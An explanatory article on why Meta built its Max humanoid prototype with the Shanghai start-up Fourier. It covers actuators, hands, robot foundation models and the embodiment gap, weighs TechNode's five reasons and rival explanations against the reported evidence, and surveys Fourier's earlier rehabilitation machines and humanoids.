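# Why Meta turned to Shanghai's Fourier to build its Max humanoid prototype

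## What a humanoid robot is made of, and who Meta and Fourier are

A humanoid robot is built roughly like a person, with two arms, two hands, usually two legs, and a head that holds cameras. In 2026 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, built a humanoid prototype named Max with the Shanghai start-up Fourier, according to The Information's *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*, which relies on unnamed sources. *Why Meta Turned to China's Fourier for Its Humanoid Robot* (Lucia, 2026), published by the technology news site TechNode, examines why one of the world's largest AI companies would go to a Shanghai start-up for a robot body. The answer depends on what a robot body consists of, which parts are hard to make, and how much work the AI company still has to do after another company has made the body.

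Meta trains a family of AI models called Muse and offers a consumer AI agent, also called Muse. It intends Max to be the agent's body. Meta committed up to $145 billion to AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Rundown Robotics' newsletter issue *Meta buys a humanoid brain*.

Fourier is a far smaller company than Meta. Gu Jie founded it in 2015 to make rehabilitation robots, including exoskeletons that help patients stand and walk again, and it now makes humanoids as well. The company describes its humanoids as "Made for AI" in *Fourier*, a profile from the World Intellectual Property Organization. It also opens some of its software so that outside developers can work with the robots.

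### From a request to a moving joint

Suppose someone in a kitchen asks a robot to pick up the cup. Microphones record the request, and cameras in the robot's head capture the counter. The robot also needs to track its own body, so a sensor in each joint measures the joint's angle, and a motion sensor in the torso measures tilt and acceleration.

All of this goes to the onboard computer. Many developers use Nvidia's Jetson modules, of which Jetson Thor is the latest. It runs AI models on the robot, so the robot doesn't have to wait for a response from a data centre. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report from a German institute that studies China, describes the modules as a combination of Nvidia's graphics processors, its robotics software and signal processing for sensors. They compute fast, but they have relatively little memory bandwidth and cannot connect to other chips, which makes them poorly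 suited to training large models. Developers therefore train a model in a data centre and then load it onto the robot.

That finished version is often a robot foundation model, a large AI model trained on many kinds of data to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes Nvidia's own model, which has two parts. A vision-language model, trained on images and text from the internet, processes the picture of the counter and the sentence about the cup ten times a second. A second network combines the result with the robot's current joint positions and generates 120 motor actions a second, in batches of 16. Each batch covers about 0.13 seconds of movement. Nvidia computed a batch in 0.064 seconds, but on a data-centre graphics card rather than a robot's own computer. If someone slides the cup aside, a later batch can target its new position.

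The robot also has to keep its balance as its arms move. Reaching forward shifts its centre of gravity, and lifting a full cup shifts it further. The American humanoid maker Figure uses a separate motion controller for balance, which it describes in *Introducing Helix 02*. The AI model sends targets for all the joints 200 times a second. The controller, a small neural network with 10 million parameters, compares them with the state of the body and sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second, correcting for balance and contact. Figure trained it in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The later stages run faster because a foot that has begun to slip needs correcting in well under a tenth of a second, while a cup on a counter seldom changes much in that time.

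What arrives at the joint is a handful of numbers. In the two-armed research robot of *AthenaZero* (2026), each motor's driver board receives five of them, a thousand times a second: a target angle, a target speed, an extra torque (turning force) and two gains. A driver usually combines such numbers as follows:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) + K_d\,(\dot q_{\text{target}} - \dot q) + \tau_{\text{extra}}$$

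Here $q$ is the angle the sensor measures, $\dot q$ is its speed, and $\tau$ is the torque the motor should produce. The first gain, $K_p$, acts like the stiffness of a spring. If the cup stands three centimetres nearer than the model estimated, a hand 30 centimetres from the elbow meets it early and the elbow stops 0.1 radians short of its target. With $K_p$ at 100 newton-metres per radian, the elbow pushes with 10 newton-metres, and the hand presses on the cup with 33 newtons, about the weight of 3.4 kilograms. With $K_p$ at 10, the hand presses with a tenth of that force and the cup probably stays upright.

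Engineers call this force control, which means controlling how hard a joint pushes as well as where it moves. It matters when a robot handles dishes, and much more when a person is in its way.

### Inside an actuator

An actuator is the unit that moves a joint, usually a motor, a gearbox, sensors and a controller in one housing. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lists the prices of the actuator parts for a small open-source humanoid. At American prices, the larger of its two actuator types contains a $129 drone motor, a $19 driver board, a $3 position sensor and $23 worth of bearings. The housing and gears are made on a desktop 3D printer for about $4, and screws and cables bring the total to $188. The robot's 22 actuators account for $3,512 of its $4,312 parts cost, or about four-fifths. The robot is only 80 centimetres tall and has plastic gears, so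 these prices are no guide to those of an adult-sized machine.

Each of the 22 gives the robot one degree of freedom, or independent way to move. Six joints are enough to put a hand at any position and angle within an arm's reach, as *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) points out. A seventh lets the elbow swing out of the way while the hand stays still.

Much of the design difficulty lies in the gearbox. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, and a gearbox trades speed for torque. If the motor turns $N$ times for each turn of the joint, the available torque rises roughly in proportion to $N$. Friction does too, and the motor's inertia, as felt by someone pushing the joint, rises with $N^2$. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 therefore gives about ten times the torque but a hundred times the inertia. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) describes this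 trade-off. An arm with a high gear ratio can lift a lot, but a person who bumps into it will find it hard to push away.

Many recent robots therefore use low gear ratios, under about 10 to 1 by the definition in *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025). An outside push then travels back through the gears and turns the motor, which changes the current in its windings. The arm in *RoboCopilot* (2025) uses this change to measure torque. The drawback is a bigger motor that runs hotter. Other designers keep the high ratio and put a spring between the gearbox and the joint, which improves force control and absorbs shocks but slows the joint's response.

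### Why hands are the hardest part

A robot's hand has to fit the same kinds of parts into something the size of a palm. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, calls a hand dexterous when it can change an object's position or angle without putting the object down. A simple two-jawed gripper fails that test because, although it could lift our cup, it could not turn the cup in its grip so that the handle faces the person who asked for it. Turning the cup requires several fingers to let go and take hold again in sequence while the others keep it from falling.

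Contact makes this hard to compute. A finger can push on the cup but cannot pull it, and the equations of motion change form every time a finger touches or leaves the surface. There are also more contact forces than motors, so the controller cannot set all of them. The hand also hides the cup from the head camera just when seeing it would be most useful. Touch sensors can detect what the camera misses, including contact, pressure and sideways slip, which is why *MIDAS Hand* (2026), an open-source design, includes them. Figure puts a camera in each palm and uses fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams.

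The mechanical problem is mostly one of space. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, compares the places where designers put the motors:

| Arrangement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A small motor at every joint, in the fingers or palm | Each joint moves independently and precisely | Heat, modest finger force, the cost of 16 to 20 tiny motors |
| Motors in the forearm that pull tendons | A light hand with many joints | Friction and slack; the tendons need tensioning and calibration |
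| A few motors that drive rigid linkages | Strong, durable and cheap | Joints move together, so the fingers can do less |

A linkage hand may have twelve joints but only six motors. Some manufacturers count joints and others count motors, so advertised degrees of freedom are a poor basis for comparing hands. The most advanced hands are converging on 20 to 22 independently driven joints, and the thumb is still the hardest part to get right.

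More joints do not guarantee a useful grip. One open-source hand in Pei's survey can form all 33 grasps in a standard catalogue, but its peak fingertip force averages only 2.14 newtons, about the weight of 220 grams. Some popular hands also fail after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object, according to companies that install robots. Leading manufacturers rate their hands for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. Taken at face value, those ratings mean a hand would last one to two months on a warehouse robot, which makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. Pei warns against using these figures to predict when hands will need replacing, because the loads and definitions of failure differ, but still considers durability more limiting now than the number of joints.

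Whether a robot needs a human-like hand is disputed. Pei cites a review of 125 papers which found that a human-like design brings no benefit for moving objects within the hand. The shape may still matter for AI training, because the closer a robot's hand is to a person's, the more a developer can use recordings of people as training data.

### A body from one company, an AI model from another

The steps in carrying out the cup command divide naturally at the joint targets. Perception and software come before them, and balance, motors and gears come after. If two companies agree on what the commands look like, one can supply the AI and the other the machine that carries them out. MERICS observed this division at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas in January 2026, where more than half of the exhibitors in the humanoid section were Chinese, while Nvidia presented AI models and simulation software.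 Figure, by contrast, develops both the AI and the machine itself.

The division isn't clean, because what a model learns depends on the body that produced its training data. Pei calls the mismatch between that body and a new one the embodiment gap and lists five components, any of which could make the robot fail to grasp the cup. The new hand may have fewer fingers. The third number in a command may mean the elbow on one robot and the wrist on another. A camera in a different spot shows the cup in a different part of the picture. Stiffer joints may squeeze harder on the same command, and a slower connection may deliver that command late.

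Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) report in *LAP* that leading robot foundation models rarely work on an unfamiliar robot without further training, even if only the gripper or the position of the wrist camera has changed. To address this, they trained a model on movements described in words, such as "move forward 5 cm". On robots absent from its training data, it succeeded just over 50 percent of the time on average, about twice the rate of the best earlier models but still far from reliable.

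*Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested one arm with two grippers that differ only in how wide they open. Models were trained to mark where on an object the gripper could take hold. For grasps that wrap around an object, the marks from a model trained on the wide gripper overlapped with the correct areas by 63.3 percent, compared with 26.6 percent for a model trained on the narrow gripper and given the same test. Transfer from the wide gripper to the narrow one worked much better than the reverse.

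Changing the arm can be easier. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a model that commanded hand positions instead of joint angles. When the researchers moved it from a six-jointed arm to a seven-jointed one, its average success rate fell only from 63.9 to 62.2 percent. Zha and colleagues found that such commands are not enough by themselves, since earlier models that used them still failed on new robots. The two findings are compatible because the successful transfer kept the same scenes and did not use the external camera, which removed one source of difference, and neither arm had to balance on two legs. *RealDexUMI* (2026) keeps the same hand as well, and its learned model runs on another robot body with changes only to the geometry calculations and the low-level controller. These results suggest that a model depends more on a particular hand than on a particular arm.

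To handle differences between robots, Nvidia gave *GR00T N1* a separate input and output stage for each type of robot, and then trains the model further on data from the particular robot that will use it. Even so, somebody has to adapt the movements, make them safe and enable the robot to recover from mistakes. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes this work as hard to see in published performance figures. A company in Meta's position can leave the motors and gears to a partner, but it still needs recordings from that partner's robot, and probably new ones whenever the robot's hands change.

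## How Max was built, and how TechNode explained the choice of Fourier

Meta and Fourier built Max in about three months, according to people familiar with the project who spoke to The Information. The outlet published their account on 31 October 2026, and almost every detail other news organisations have printed about the robot comes from it. In the first days of November, neither company had formally announced the project. The evidence for why Meta chose Fourier is therefore indirect. It consists of what the robot can do, who worked on it and where, and the few sentences each company has given reporters.

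### The timeline

Meta demonstrated Max to employees at an internal robotics summit in late August, Lucia writes in TechNode's analysis. No published account gives a start date for the work. Counting back three months from the summit suggests late May or early June, but the work may have started earlier, because the companies could have finished the robot some weeks before they showed it.

Li-Chen Miller, Meta's vice president of product for robotics, spent nearly two months at Fourier's Shanghai factory and was directly involved in the development, according to *Meta与中企傅利叶合作开发机器人 官方回应* (2026), a report by the technology site Kuai Keji on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). Meta's robotics team also travelled to China, according to Liu and Tao's *Meta’s reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state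 newspaper.

If Miller's whole stay fell before the summit, a Meta vice president was on site for about two-thirds of the project. That is a long time for a vice president to be there just to buy a few robots. It makes more sense if Meta was still deciding what it wanted while Fourier was building the robots. Someone in the factory can settle a question about the head or hands in an afternoon, whereas a colleague in California, 15 hours behind Shanghai in summer, would often answer the next day.

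The companies began work on Max 2 in September. That month Meta advertised for a robotics supplier development engineer in Shanghai, and in October it advertised for a product design engineer in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry. Kuai Keji also reports an opening for a technical project manager in Shenzhen, and says the Shanghai job involves helping to take robots from prototype to volume production. Liu and Tao say the Shenzhen design job covers early design and validation through to mass production.

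These job postings deserve some weight because they are public, while The Information's sources are unnamed. They are good evidence that Meta wants lasting ties with Chinese robot suppliers, but weaker evidence about Max, because neither account connects the jobs with Fourier. An engineer hired to develop suppliers might well spend the first year looking for alternatives to Fourier.

### The robot, and what Meta wanted from it

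Max is about 1.5 metres tall, weighs about 48 kilograms and runs on Nvidia's Jetson Thor. A screen on its head imitates human facial expressions, its chest holds two speakers, and its five-fingered hands can pick up small bottles and toys. The Chinese technology news site TMTPost (钛媒体) adds in *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”* that the robot has a separate software platform for motion control. This matches the usual split between AI model and motion controller. It is unclear whether Meta or Fourier wrote the software.

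According to Kuai Keji's report on 凤凰网, the companies started from the hardware and experience of Fourier's three earlier generations of humanoids. They changed the body's proportions, the structure of the head, the display and the cameras, and they added hands and a kind of shoe. The reported changes don't include new leg joints, gearboxes or a new balance system, though the list may be incomplete. If it is roughly right, the three months went into adapting a working humanoid, which is a much smaller job than developing one. Fourier began its humanoid programme in 2019, so the full development time behind Max is closer to seven years.

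Several of the changes are to parts of the robot that a person in the room would look at or talk to, which fits Meta's requirements. Lucia, citing The Information, writes that Meta wanted Max to recognise voices from five metres away, interpret gestures from three, maintain eye contact, and signal states such as listening or being unsure.

The distances make it hard for a robot to hear speech and recognise gestures. In open air, a voice is 25 times weaker at five metres than at one. Indoors, the walls reflect some of the sound back, but the echoes blur the words, and the robot's own fans and gearboxes are much closer to its microphones than the speaker is. Gestures are harder to recognise at a distance because the camera captures less detail. If a head camera covers 90 degrees with 1,920 pixels, an open hand ten centimetres wide and three metres away spans about 32 pixels near the centre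 of the picture. That should be enough to tell a raised palm from a fist in good light, but it leaves little margin in a dim living room.

Eye contact and visible states help a person predict what the robot will do. Someone who asks Max for a cup and sees nothing happen for two seconds can't tell whether the robot missed the request, misunderstood it or is still computing. The person knows to wait if the face shows attention, and to repeat the request if it shows doubt. Eye contact is hard to achieve on a flat screen because a drawn face that looks straight ahead appears to look at everyone in the room, so the robot probably has to turn its head as well.

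All of these are things Meta wanted, and no one has published a test of whether Max achieved them. The plans for Max 2 give some idea of what the first version lacked:

| Part | Max | Planned for Max 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Torso | Based on Fourier's earlier robots, with changed proportions | A redesigned structure |
| Hands | Five fingers, able to pick up small bottles and toys | New mechanics for more precise handling |
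| Display | A screen that shows facial expressions | A projector in addition, to show visual content |
| Sensors | Cameras changed from Fourier's earlier robots | Extra sensors for going up and down stairs |

The new hands will probably make some of Meta's training data unusable. The stair sensors matter because the robot is supposed to work in people's homes. When it carries a laundry basket, the basket blocks its head camera's view of the next step, and a fall on the stairs could injure anyone below.

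Public accounts omit several basic figures, including the number of powered joints, the battery life, the walking speed and the weight Max can lift. More important, it is unclear whether an AI model or a remote human operator controlled the hands at the August demonstration. The two would look much the same to an audience, but only an AI-controlled grasp would show that Meta's software could already use Fourier's robot body.

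Reports also differ on who at Meta described such robots as a physical form of Muse. BigGo ファイナンス's *メタ、中国のフーリエと3カ月で「Max」ヒューマノイドロボットを開発 Museの「身体」として* (2026), a one-paragraph summary on a Japanese financial news site, attributes the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. TMTPost and Hintze's *Meta bringt seine KI auf zwei Beine*, an article on the technology site Notebookcheck, attribute it to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Bosworth is very probably correct, because The Information's page lists him and not Zuckerberg among its subject tags, and both outlets that name him add that the remark was made inside the company. Both also apply the remark to humanoid robots in general, so it is evidence of what Meta hopes to do with such machines but little evidence of how much of Muse was running on Max in August.

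### How firm the reports are

Many outlets carried the story, but this adds little to its reliability because they relied on the same unnamed people. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its item on AsiaOne, *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026). News agencies often say this when they pass on another outlet's exclusive, and it doesn't mean the report is wrong. Still, the robot's height and weight, Miller's stay in Shanghai and the plans for Max 2 all have a single origin.

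There is better evidence that the collaboration exists, because a Meta spokesperson described its purpose to The Information. According to Kuai Keji, the spokesperson said that the work with Fourier is mainly for internal research and experiments, and that Meta has no current plan to sell the prototypes. 凤凰网's *Meta被曝联手中国企业开发人形机器人，傅利叶CEO回应* (2026), a short news item of 2 November, notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed the partnership. The two reports are compatible, since the spokesperson was answering one reporter's questions, not making a public announcement.

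Fourier has said even less. Its chief executive, Gu Jie, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that it was not convenient to reply for now. The company told the Global Times on 2 November that it would share any further updates through official channels, and gave a similar answer to The Paper, a Shanghai news site. Suppliers to large technology companies commonly sign confidentiality agreements, so Fourier would probably stay quiet whether or not the report's details are accurate.

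Meta's statement that it has no plan to sell these prototypes does not rule out a later product. According to TechNode's first news item on the subject, *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China’s Fourier* (2026), the prototypes are meant to support the development of a future consumer robot, though Meta has set no launch date. TMTPost attributes the same aim to people familiar with the project. This matters for the choice of Fourier because a good partner for building a few research robots may not suit a product that has to be cheap, durable and legal to sell in the United States.

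### TechNode's five reasons

Lucia published the analysis on 4 November, four days after The Information's report. Its account of Max comes from that report, but the five reasons it gives for Meta's choice of Fourier are mostly Lucia's own interpretation of the report and Fourier's history. They are an existing robot platform, engineers who can adapt it quickly, a nearby supply chain, experience with robots that interact with people, and ties to Nvidia's robotics software.

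Fourier's existing platform is the best-supported reason for the choice. Lucia writes that the collaboration "may suggest" that Fourier brought an established hardware platform, and points to the humanoids the company released between 2023 and 2025. The caution is reasonable, since this is an inference from a product list. Kuai Keji offers more direct evidence, reporting that the companies based Max on Fourier's three earlier generations. A partner without a working humanoid would first have had to develop legs, joints and balance control, so Meta could hardly have had a prototype by August.

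An existing platform explains why Meta went to an established robot maker, but not why it chose Fourier, because other companies had platforms too. According to TechNode's introduction to the analysis, the market research firm Omdia ranked Fourier sixth in the world by humanoid shipments in 2025, so five companies shipped more.

Lucia also uses "may suggest" when discussing Fourier's engineers. The evidence is the speed of the project, about three months for a customised robot. This is impressive if the figure is right, but Meta could not have known it when it chose a partner. Speed could have been a reason only if Meta expected it, perhaps because Fourier had modified robots quickly for earlier customers or had promised a short schedule. Some of the credit may also belong to Meta, whose own people were in the factory. A fair test would compare Fourier with another robot maker given the same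 requirements and the same help from the customer, but nobody has reported one.

Lucia writes that speed and supply "may have mattered too", and cites Meta's remark about components. According to Kuai Keji, a Meta spokesperson told The Information that Meta faces the same reality as the rest of the industry when sourcing parts that are not readily available in the United States. This is the closest Meta has come to an explanation. The remark is much milder than Kuai Keji's headline, which presented it as an official response that buying parts in America is too hard.

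The spokesperson's remark, as relayed, does not name the components. They are most likely actuators and hands, because these contain most of a humanoid's specialised parts. The remark by itself also does not explain why Meta needed a Chinese partner, since an American company can order Chinese motors and gearboxes and assemble the robot at home. The argument for working in Shanghai is that engineers can repeatedly revise and test parts faster there. An engineer who finds that a finger joint is too weak can get a modified part from a nearby supplier and try it within days, while a team in California also has to wait for shipping and customs each time. A few such delays could use up much of the three-month schedule. Any robot maker with good suppliers nearby would have this advantage, so it is a reason to choose China over the United States, but not to choose Fourier over its Chinese competitors.

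A reason more specific to Fourier is its experience with robots that interact with people. Lucia writes that Fourier's capabilities "closely matched" what Meta wanted, citing the company's years of making rehabilitation machines, which taught it about motion control, force feedback and how people and machines work together. Lucia also cites GR-3, a humanoid for care and companionship that Fourier launched in 2025. It can see, hear and sense touch.

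The two pieces of evidence support different parts of Meta's list. A rehabilitation exoskeleton is strapped to the patient, so its makers learn a lot about how hard a joint may push, but it doesn't need to hear a voice across a room or make eye contact. GR-3 is the closer precedent for the hearing, seeing and signalling that Meta asked for. But the match is less complete than Lucia's wording implies, because Meta and Fourier changed the head, display and cameras, the parts that matter most for those abilities. They would have had less reason to change Fourier's existing head if it had been good enough. Lucia's milder description of Fourier's experience as a relevant starting point fits the evidence better.

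Lucia's remaining reason is Fourier's connection to Nvidia. In 2024 Nvidia named Fourier among the humanoid developers working with Project GR00T, its programme for robot foundation models, and researchers later demonstrated household tasks on Fourier's GR-1. Lucia concludes that this wider ecosystem "also helped". This is plausible, because engineers who have already run Nvidia's software on one robot should need less time to install Nvidia's computer in the next. But Fourier was only one of several developers that Nvidia named. Max's Jetson Thor computer is also weak evidence, because Nvidia sells it to many robot makers, and a robot can use it without Nvidia's AI models. Meta trains its own models and may have wanted only the computer.

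Lucia uses "may" for the platform and the supply chain, although a reported fact about Max's design supports one and a remark from Meta supports the other. Lucia states the match with Meta's requirements and the help from Nvidia without hedging, although neither Meta nor anyone close to the project has been reported as saying that either factor influenced the choice. The analysis makes a good case that Fourier was suitable, but it does not show that Fourier was the most suitable, because Lucia does not compare it with any other robot maker when setting out the reasons.

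### Other explanations

Chen Jing, a vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, emphasizes cost more. Chen told Liu and Tao that Fourier's products cost significantly less than those of American competitors and that the company has proven experience in mass production. If the report of a partnership is accurate, Chen argued, this combination would explain why Meta chose Fourier over an American company. The lower cost comes from China's supply chain, which makes a high proportion of the motors, gearboxes and sensors domestically. Finished Chinese robots, according to Chen, cost a fraction of the price of comparable American ones.

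Chen gives no prices. The article also warrants some caution because it uses the Max project to argue that separating the Chinese and American robot industries would be unrealistic, a convenient conclusion for a Chinese state newspaper.

The larger problem is that cost should hardly matter for a few prototypes. Even if Meta had ordered ten robots at $1 million each, which is probably far too high, it would have spent $10 million, less than 0.01 percent of the $145 billion it may spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Cost becomes decisive only if Meta intends to sell the robots to households, where a difference of several thousand dollars could decide whether people buy them. In that case it would make sense to start with a partner whose designs already use cheap parts, since replacing the actuators later would mean repeating much of the testing. The job postings in Shanghai and Shenzhen fit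 this explanation, but Meta's description of the work as research fits it less well.

*傅利叶融资困局* (2026), an article from the technology desk of Phoenix (凤凰网) on Fourier's difficulties in raising money, gives a less flattering account. It cites several unnamed people in the industry who say the supposed joint development was really original design manufacturing, in which a company designs and makes a product that its customer uses or sells under the customer's own name. They say Fourier supplied only a few robots to Meta and to Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, on the same terms. In their account, Fourier bore costs itself to win famous customers and can expect little steady income from either.

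Fourier had a motive to do this. It raised nearly 800 million yuan in early 2025, but a person close to the company told Phoenix that it was now under considerable financial pressure and had laid off some of its research and development staff. It could still be short of money despite the investors Lucia lists, among them SoftBank's Vision Fund 2, which led a 400 million yuan round in 2022. Its early investors have been waiting for a stock market listing so they can sell their shares. The rival robot makers Unitree and UBTech have already listed, while Fourier has not yet filed a prospectus, where Meta's name would be useful.

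Unlike TechNode's reasons, this account explains why Meta would choose the company in sixth place. A larger competitor with plenty of orders might have refused to redesign its robot for a customer who wanted only a few, or charged heavily for the work. Fourier may have been the most willing partner as well as a capable one.

Phoenix's account is open to doubt, however. Its sources are as anonymous as The Information's, and people elsewhere in the industry may have competed with Fourier for the same work. Miller's long stay also suggests closer cooperation than a small order of samples would need. Work on Max 2 has started, but it may be either the next stage of a joint project or a second small order. The contract terms would settle much of this, especially who paid for the engineering and who owns the finished design, but neither company has disclosed them.

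Safety around people may be another reason Meta chose Fourier. A robot in a home will sooner or later bump into someone or fall over. If Max's centre of gravity is at half its height, a fall releases about 350 joules, as much as a 3.6-kilogram weight dropped from ten metres. A lighter robot of the same height would release less energy, and Max's 48 kilograms is fairly light for a machine of its height with two arms, two legs and a battery. The robot also needs good force control for gentler contact, such as handing over a cup. Fourier has had to learn this by making rehabilitation machines for patients who may be weak or in pain.

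This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it, Fourier's history and Meta's aim of putting robots in homes, is thin. The requirements Lucia relays from The Information include no limit on force or speed and no safety standard. Meta may have had such requirements without anyone mentioning them to a reporter, or it may have left them for a later version, since it can tell employees at a demonstration to keep their distance. Experience with exoskeletons also transfers only partly, because an exoskeleton moves with a patient whose position it can measure, while a free-standing humanoid can encounter people unexpectedly and has to stay upright when they push it.

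Fourier may also have appealed to Meta because it was willing to leave the AI to others. Meta wanted a body for Muse, and a robot maker with its own AI ambitions, such as Figure, would have had little reason to give a competitor access to its joint controls and sensor data. Fourier's "Made for AI" slogan and partly open software suggest that it welcomes customers who bring their own AI. If Phoenix's sources are right about AWS, Fourier had also supplied robots to a second American technology company under a similar arrangement, which would make supplying bodies for other companies' AI a regular part of its business.

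Hintze points out that the arrangement makes Meta partly dependent on a Chinese supplier in a field that matters for security. A household robot carries cameras and microphones through people's homes, and many Americans worry that it could leak data or that someone abroad could control it remotely. The American communications regulator has blocked new foreign-made robots of this kind, citing security risks. Meta can study Max in its own laboratories despite these concerns, but it could not sell a successor to American households without resolving them.

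## What Fourier had already built before Max

By the summer of 2026 Fourier had launched three full-size humanoids and a smaller one whose design files anyone could download. It had also spent eleven years making machines that push and pull on hospital patients without hurting them. These products are a better guide to what Meta was getting than most reports on Max, because Fourier's humanoid manuals include details such as battery weight and the torque of each joint.

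### From hospital machines to humanoids

Fourier built its first exoskeletons and training machines for people who had lost movement, often after a stroke. According to WIPO, the company now offers more than 40 robotic products and has served more than 2,000 hospitals and institutions in 40 countries and areas.

Some of these machines are close to laboratory equipment. Sacra, an investment research site, describes one called MetaMotus Galileo, which is unrelated to Meta. The patient stands on a platform that tilts and shifts in front of a 180-degree screen, while force plates measure how the feet press down and wireless sensors record muscle activity. Knowing how people keep their balance on a moving floor is useful for building a walking robot, but it is unclear how much Fourier used such recordings for its humanoids.

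Fourier already had underlying technology in sensors and body structures when it began its humanoid programme, according to Xinhua's *China tech startup launches humanoid robot at Shanghai AI event* (2023), and it saw a large market for general-purpose robots.

### How a rehabilitation robot yields to a push

A stroke patient's weak one-handed push on a motorised handle would normally fail to move it, because the mechanism behind the handle weighs several kilograms and its gearbox adds friction. A typical machine solves this with a control loop that runs hundreds of times a second.

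A force sensor under the handle measures the push. The controller subtracts the part that comes from the weight of the patient's arm and of the mechanism, which leaves the patient's own effort, $F$. It then calculates how a light, imaginary object would move under that force:

$$m\,\dot v + b\,v = F$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the handle, $m$ is the mass the patient should feel, and $b$ is the drag, like that on a spoon in honey. Finally, the motors move the handle at the calculated speed. If $m$ is 2 kilograms and $b$ is 25 newton-seconds per metre, a push of 5 newtons (about the weight of half a litre of water) brings the handle to 0.2 metres per second in about a quarter of a second.

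A therapist can lower $b$ to make the exercise easier or raise it to make the patient work harder. Many machines also apply a gentle spring force when the hand strays from the intended path, and help a little when the patient stalls. If a muscle spasm produces a sudden large force, the handle gives way or stops. Engineers call this admittance control. A controller can instead measure the joint's position and command a torque, with a low stiffness gain so that the joint gives way, as the soft elbow did when the hand met the cup too early. An exoskeleton can use either method at the hip and knee.

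Part of this skill transfers directly. RoboticsTomorrow's *Fourier Unveils the Next-Generation Humanoid Robot GR-2* (2024) describes lead-through programming, in which a person guides the robot's arm through a task by hand while the robot records the movement. The arm has to carry its own weight and follow a light push, as the handle does. The same skill lets a household robot release a cup when someone tugs at it, or stop pressing when its forearm touches someone's shoulder.

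Fourier's humanoids may sense force differently from the French humanoid Pyrène, which has force sensors in its wrists and ankles to detect outside forces, according to CNRS News' *pyrene a new humanoid robot*. Fourier lists position sensors but no force or torque sensors for its humanoids' joints, so the robots probably estimate a push from motor current. This method is cheaper but less accurate, because gearbox friction hides light touches.

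Balance is the part that a rehabilitation company has to learn from the beginning. A training machine rests on the floor, so it can yield freely. When a humanoid's arm yields, some of the force still reaches its feet. If someone leans on Max's chest, a metre above the floor, with a force of 50 newtons, the point where the robot's weight rests on the ground has to move by

$$\frac{50 \times 1}{48 \times 9.8} \approx 0.11 \text{ metres},$$

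which is about half the length of a foot on a robot that size. The robot then has to lean into the push or step back, and there may be a chair behind it.

An emergency stop has different consequences on a humanoid than on an arm-training machine. The red button on GR-3, Fourier's newest full-size humanoid, immediately cuts power to the actuators, according to Fourier's *About GR-3*. Cutting power to an arm-training machine leaves the patient holding a limp handle, but a 71-kilogram humanoid will fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

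### The humanoids, from GR-1 to GR Nano

The figures below, except those for GR Nano, come from Fourier's manuals and brochures. The technology site Kuai Keji (快科技), in *桌面猫猫头机器人GR Nano亮相* (2026), describes GR Nano as a small companion for a desk or bedside table, so it resembles the rest of the family more in looks than in mechanics.

| Robot | Height | Weight | Degrees of freedom | Hands | Sensors | Purpose |
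|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-1 (July 2023) | 1.65 m | 52 to 60 kg | Up to 44 | Six degrees of freedom each, or grippers | Depth cameras, motion sensor, microphones | Research, reception, inspection, rehabilitation |
| GR-2 (September 2024) | 1.75 m | 63 kg | Up to 53 | Six each, or 12 with touch sensors | Two-lens camera, motion sensor, microphone | Research, reception, manufacturing, rehabilitation |
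| N1 (April 2025) | About 1.3 m | 38 to 39 kg | 23 | None | Motion sensor, optional camera | Open platform for developers |
| GR-3 (August 2025) | 1.65 m | 71 kg | Up to 55 | Six or 12 each | Camera, four microphones, 31 pressure sensors, motion sensor | Companionship and care |
| GR Nano (July 2026) | Desktop size | Not stated | Not stated | Cannot carry objects | Touch | Personal companionship |

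Fourier has published different weights for GR-1. *About GR-1* gives about 52 kilograms, while Fourier (2025) gives 55 or 60 in its brochure, depending on the version. The listed degrees of freedom also vary, with a maximum of 54 in an older Chinese brochure because that version could have hands with 11 degrees of freedom each instead of six.

Hands also explain why the number of joints appears to grow from one generation to the next. Without them, GR-1 has 32 powered joints, GR-2 has 29 and GR-3 has 31. All three have six joints in each leg and seven in each arm. GR-2 lost two directions of movement at the waist and one at the neck, and GR-3 regained the two at the waist. The basic layout has hardly changed since 2023, which suits a platform that other people are supposed to adapt.

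In GR-1's ankles and wrists, two motors jointly drive two directions of movement through a linkage, so the controller has to coordinate both motors to produce a single tilt. Fourier gave GR-2 a serial layout instead, with one joint after another. According to The Robot Report, the company said this made the robot easier to debug, cheaper to make and easier to move from simulation to reality. Fourier also ran the power and data cables inside the body, which makes modules easier to swap.

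Battery life also improved. GR-1 runs for about an hour and takes more than five hours to charge. GR-2 runs for about two hours. GR-3 runs for about three hours, charges in an hour and a half, and has batteries that can be swapped while it is on.

Fourier's humanoids have not become stronger, at least at the hands. When the company launched GR-1, Xinhua reported its figure of a 50-kilogram load, nearly the robot's own weight. But the GR-1 manual lists about three kilograms per hand, and Fourier gives the same figure for GR-2 and GR-3. That is enough for a full kettle but not a heavy bag of shopping, so Meta would have needed stronger arms if it wanted Max to lift much more.

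### What a complete robot body contains

N1's first open-source package covered what a developer needs to build the whole robot. It contained a complete parts list, structural drawings, assembly instructions, the core control system and basic software, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Robotics Pioneer Fourier Unveils First Open-Source Android*. This was unusual for Fourier, which normally protects its hardware designs and open-sources only selected software.

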